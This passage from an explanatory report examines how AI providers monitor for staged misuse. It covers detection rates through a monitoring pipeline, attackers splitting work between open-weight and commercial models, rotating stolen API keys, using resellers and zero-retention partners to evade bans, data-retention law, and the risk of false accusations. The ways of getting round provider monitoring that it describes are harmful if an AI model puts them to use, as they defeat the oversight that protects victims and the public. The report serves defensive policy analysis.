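| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the activity | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags the attack | 90% | 855 |
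| Later filters keep the flag | 75% | 641 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 80% | 513 |

A company that published only the monitor's result would report 90%, even though reviewers escalated about half of the attacks. The real share could be even lower, because an attacker would prefer unmonitored activity.

GovAI also asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, the figure missing from the account of the espionage campaign. Finally, it recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones. For staged misuse, companies would need to plant whole campaigns spread over several sessions or accounts, because tests on single transcripts cannot measure how well a system links signals.

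Customers' agents are harder to review than internal ones. A company can ask an employee what an internal agent was supposed to do, and it owns the systems the agent works on. Neither is usually true of customers' agents, and a popular service also has far more traffic to review.

### Open models and resold access

Attackers can do part of their work where the provider has no records. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are approaching the cyber abilities of the leading commercial models, and that underground markets sell models with their safeguards removed. An attacker could plan a theft on such a model and use a commercial service for only one difficult step, leaving the provider with one weak signal and no others to link it to.

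The platform behind the virus research already divided its traffic in a similar way. It was built to use another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse. In a separate case, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

Companies can recover some of these missing pieces by sharing evidence, as happened with the tip from OpenAI. Victims may also notice an attack that the provider can't see. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers current AI attack frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, according to Martin, but it warns that future versions may be stealthier.

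When someone uses resold or stolen access, the activity stays on the service but appears under someone else's name. One French-speaking activist ran attacks for a month using only stolen API keys. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the activist's list were broken into. The activist's software rotated the keys, which mixed the activist's requests with those of the keys' owners. A monitor that scored each account would have combined the attacker's steps with the owner's ordinary work, and might have led the provider to suspend the owner's account.

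Anthropic investigated a reseller's account that served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Linking all the activity on that account would wrongly treat unrelated customers as one attacker. A provider could also make the opposite error, because a single attacker can buy access from several resellers and appear to be several customers. The limit that Sun and colleagues proved for unlinkable accounts then applies.

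Bans may not last long. The operator of the research platform regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. A provider that deletes its evidence after a ban would have to recognise a returning operator without it.

### Keeping and reading customers' conversations

This linking depends on stored conversations, many of which contain personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than it needs, and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than its purpose requires, but it sets no fixed time limit. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. A provider that wants to keep conversations for a year in case they are part of a slow attack would have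 to justify that period. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which may include some automatic bans.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to its most capable class of models. All but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved other models, so the rule would not have preserved evidence of them. The exception was a case of model copying. Even if the rule had applied, 30 days would barely have covered the activist's attacks, which lasted a month.

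Staged misuse is harder to detect when customers have zero data retention. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but it cannot link that request to earlier ones. The research platform used zero retention to hide its customers' requests, which continued to reach Claude after the bans through partners that also had zero retention. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology capabilities will require some data retention, along with evidence about users and their institutions.

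Investigations can also expose the data of people who have done nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic's investigators came across the data of people who had never chosen to use Claude. One was an engineer whose requests revealed working passwords from several large Chinese companies. OpenAI has proposed automatic analysis that returns only limited signals, which would reduce this exposure but also give human reviewers less evidence for deciding whether a link is real.

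### Missed campaigns and false accusations

Case reports do not show how many campaigns a company missed. The study by Guru and colleagues covers only the 832 accounts for which investigators had enough detail, and the cases from September 2026 are ones that Anthropic considered especially notable or new. Trends are therefore hard to interpret. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

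The rate of false accusations is just as uncertain, because Anthropic does not say how many of the people it banned were innocent or how many investigations cleared the user. Linking accounts adds to the risk of false accusations because it extends suspicion from one account to others. Eight of the nine accounts in the drone case did only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the actor, so it presumably banned these eight too. That was reasonable if the same people controlled all nine, but outsiders can't check this from the published evidence.

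Public accusations are also difficult to test. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers accused in February had responded publicly at the time. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions too. This independent support makes the accusation against DeepSeek more credible, but OpenAI is also a competitor, and its statement does not confirm which accounts belonged to the campaign.

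Linking signals could affect innocent people, and one search gives a rough idea of how many. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A monitor that banned users based on their institution alone would have been wrong in most of these cases.

A company could plant test campaigns to help measure how many attacks it misses. It could also publish how many bans it reverses on appeal as an estimate of false accusations, although that count would miss innocent users who never appeal and include guilty users who appeal successfully.
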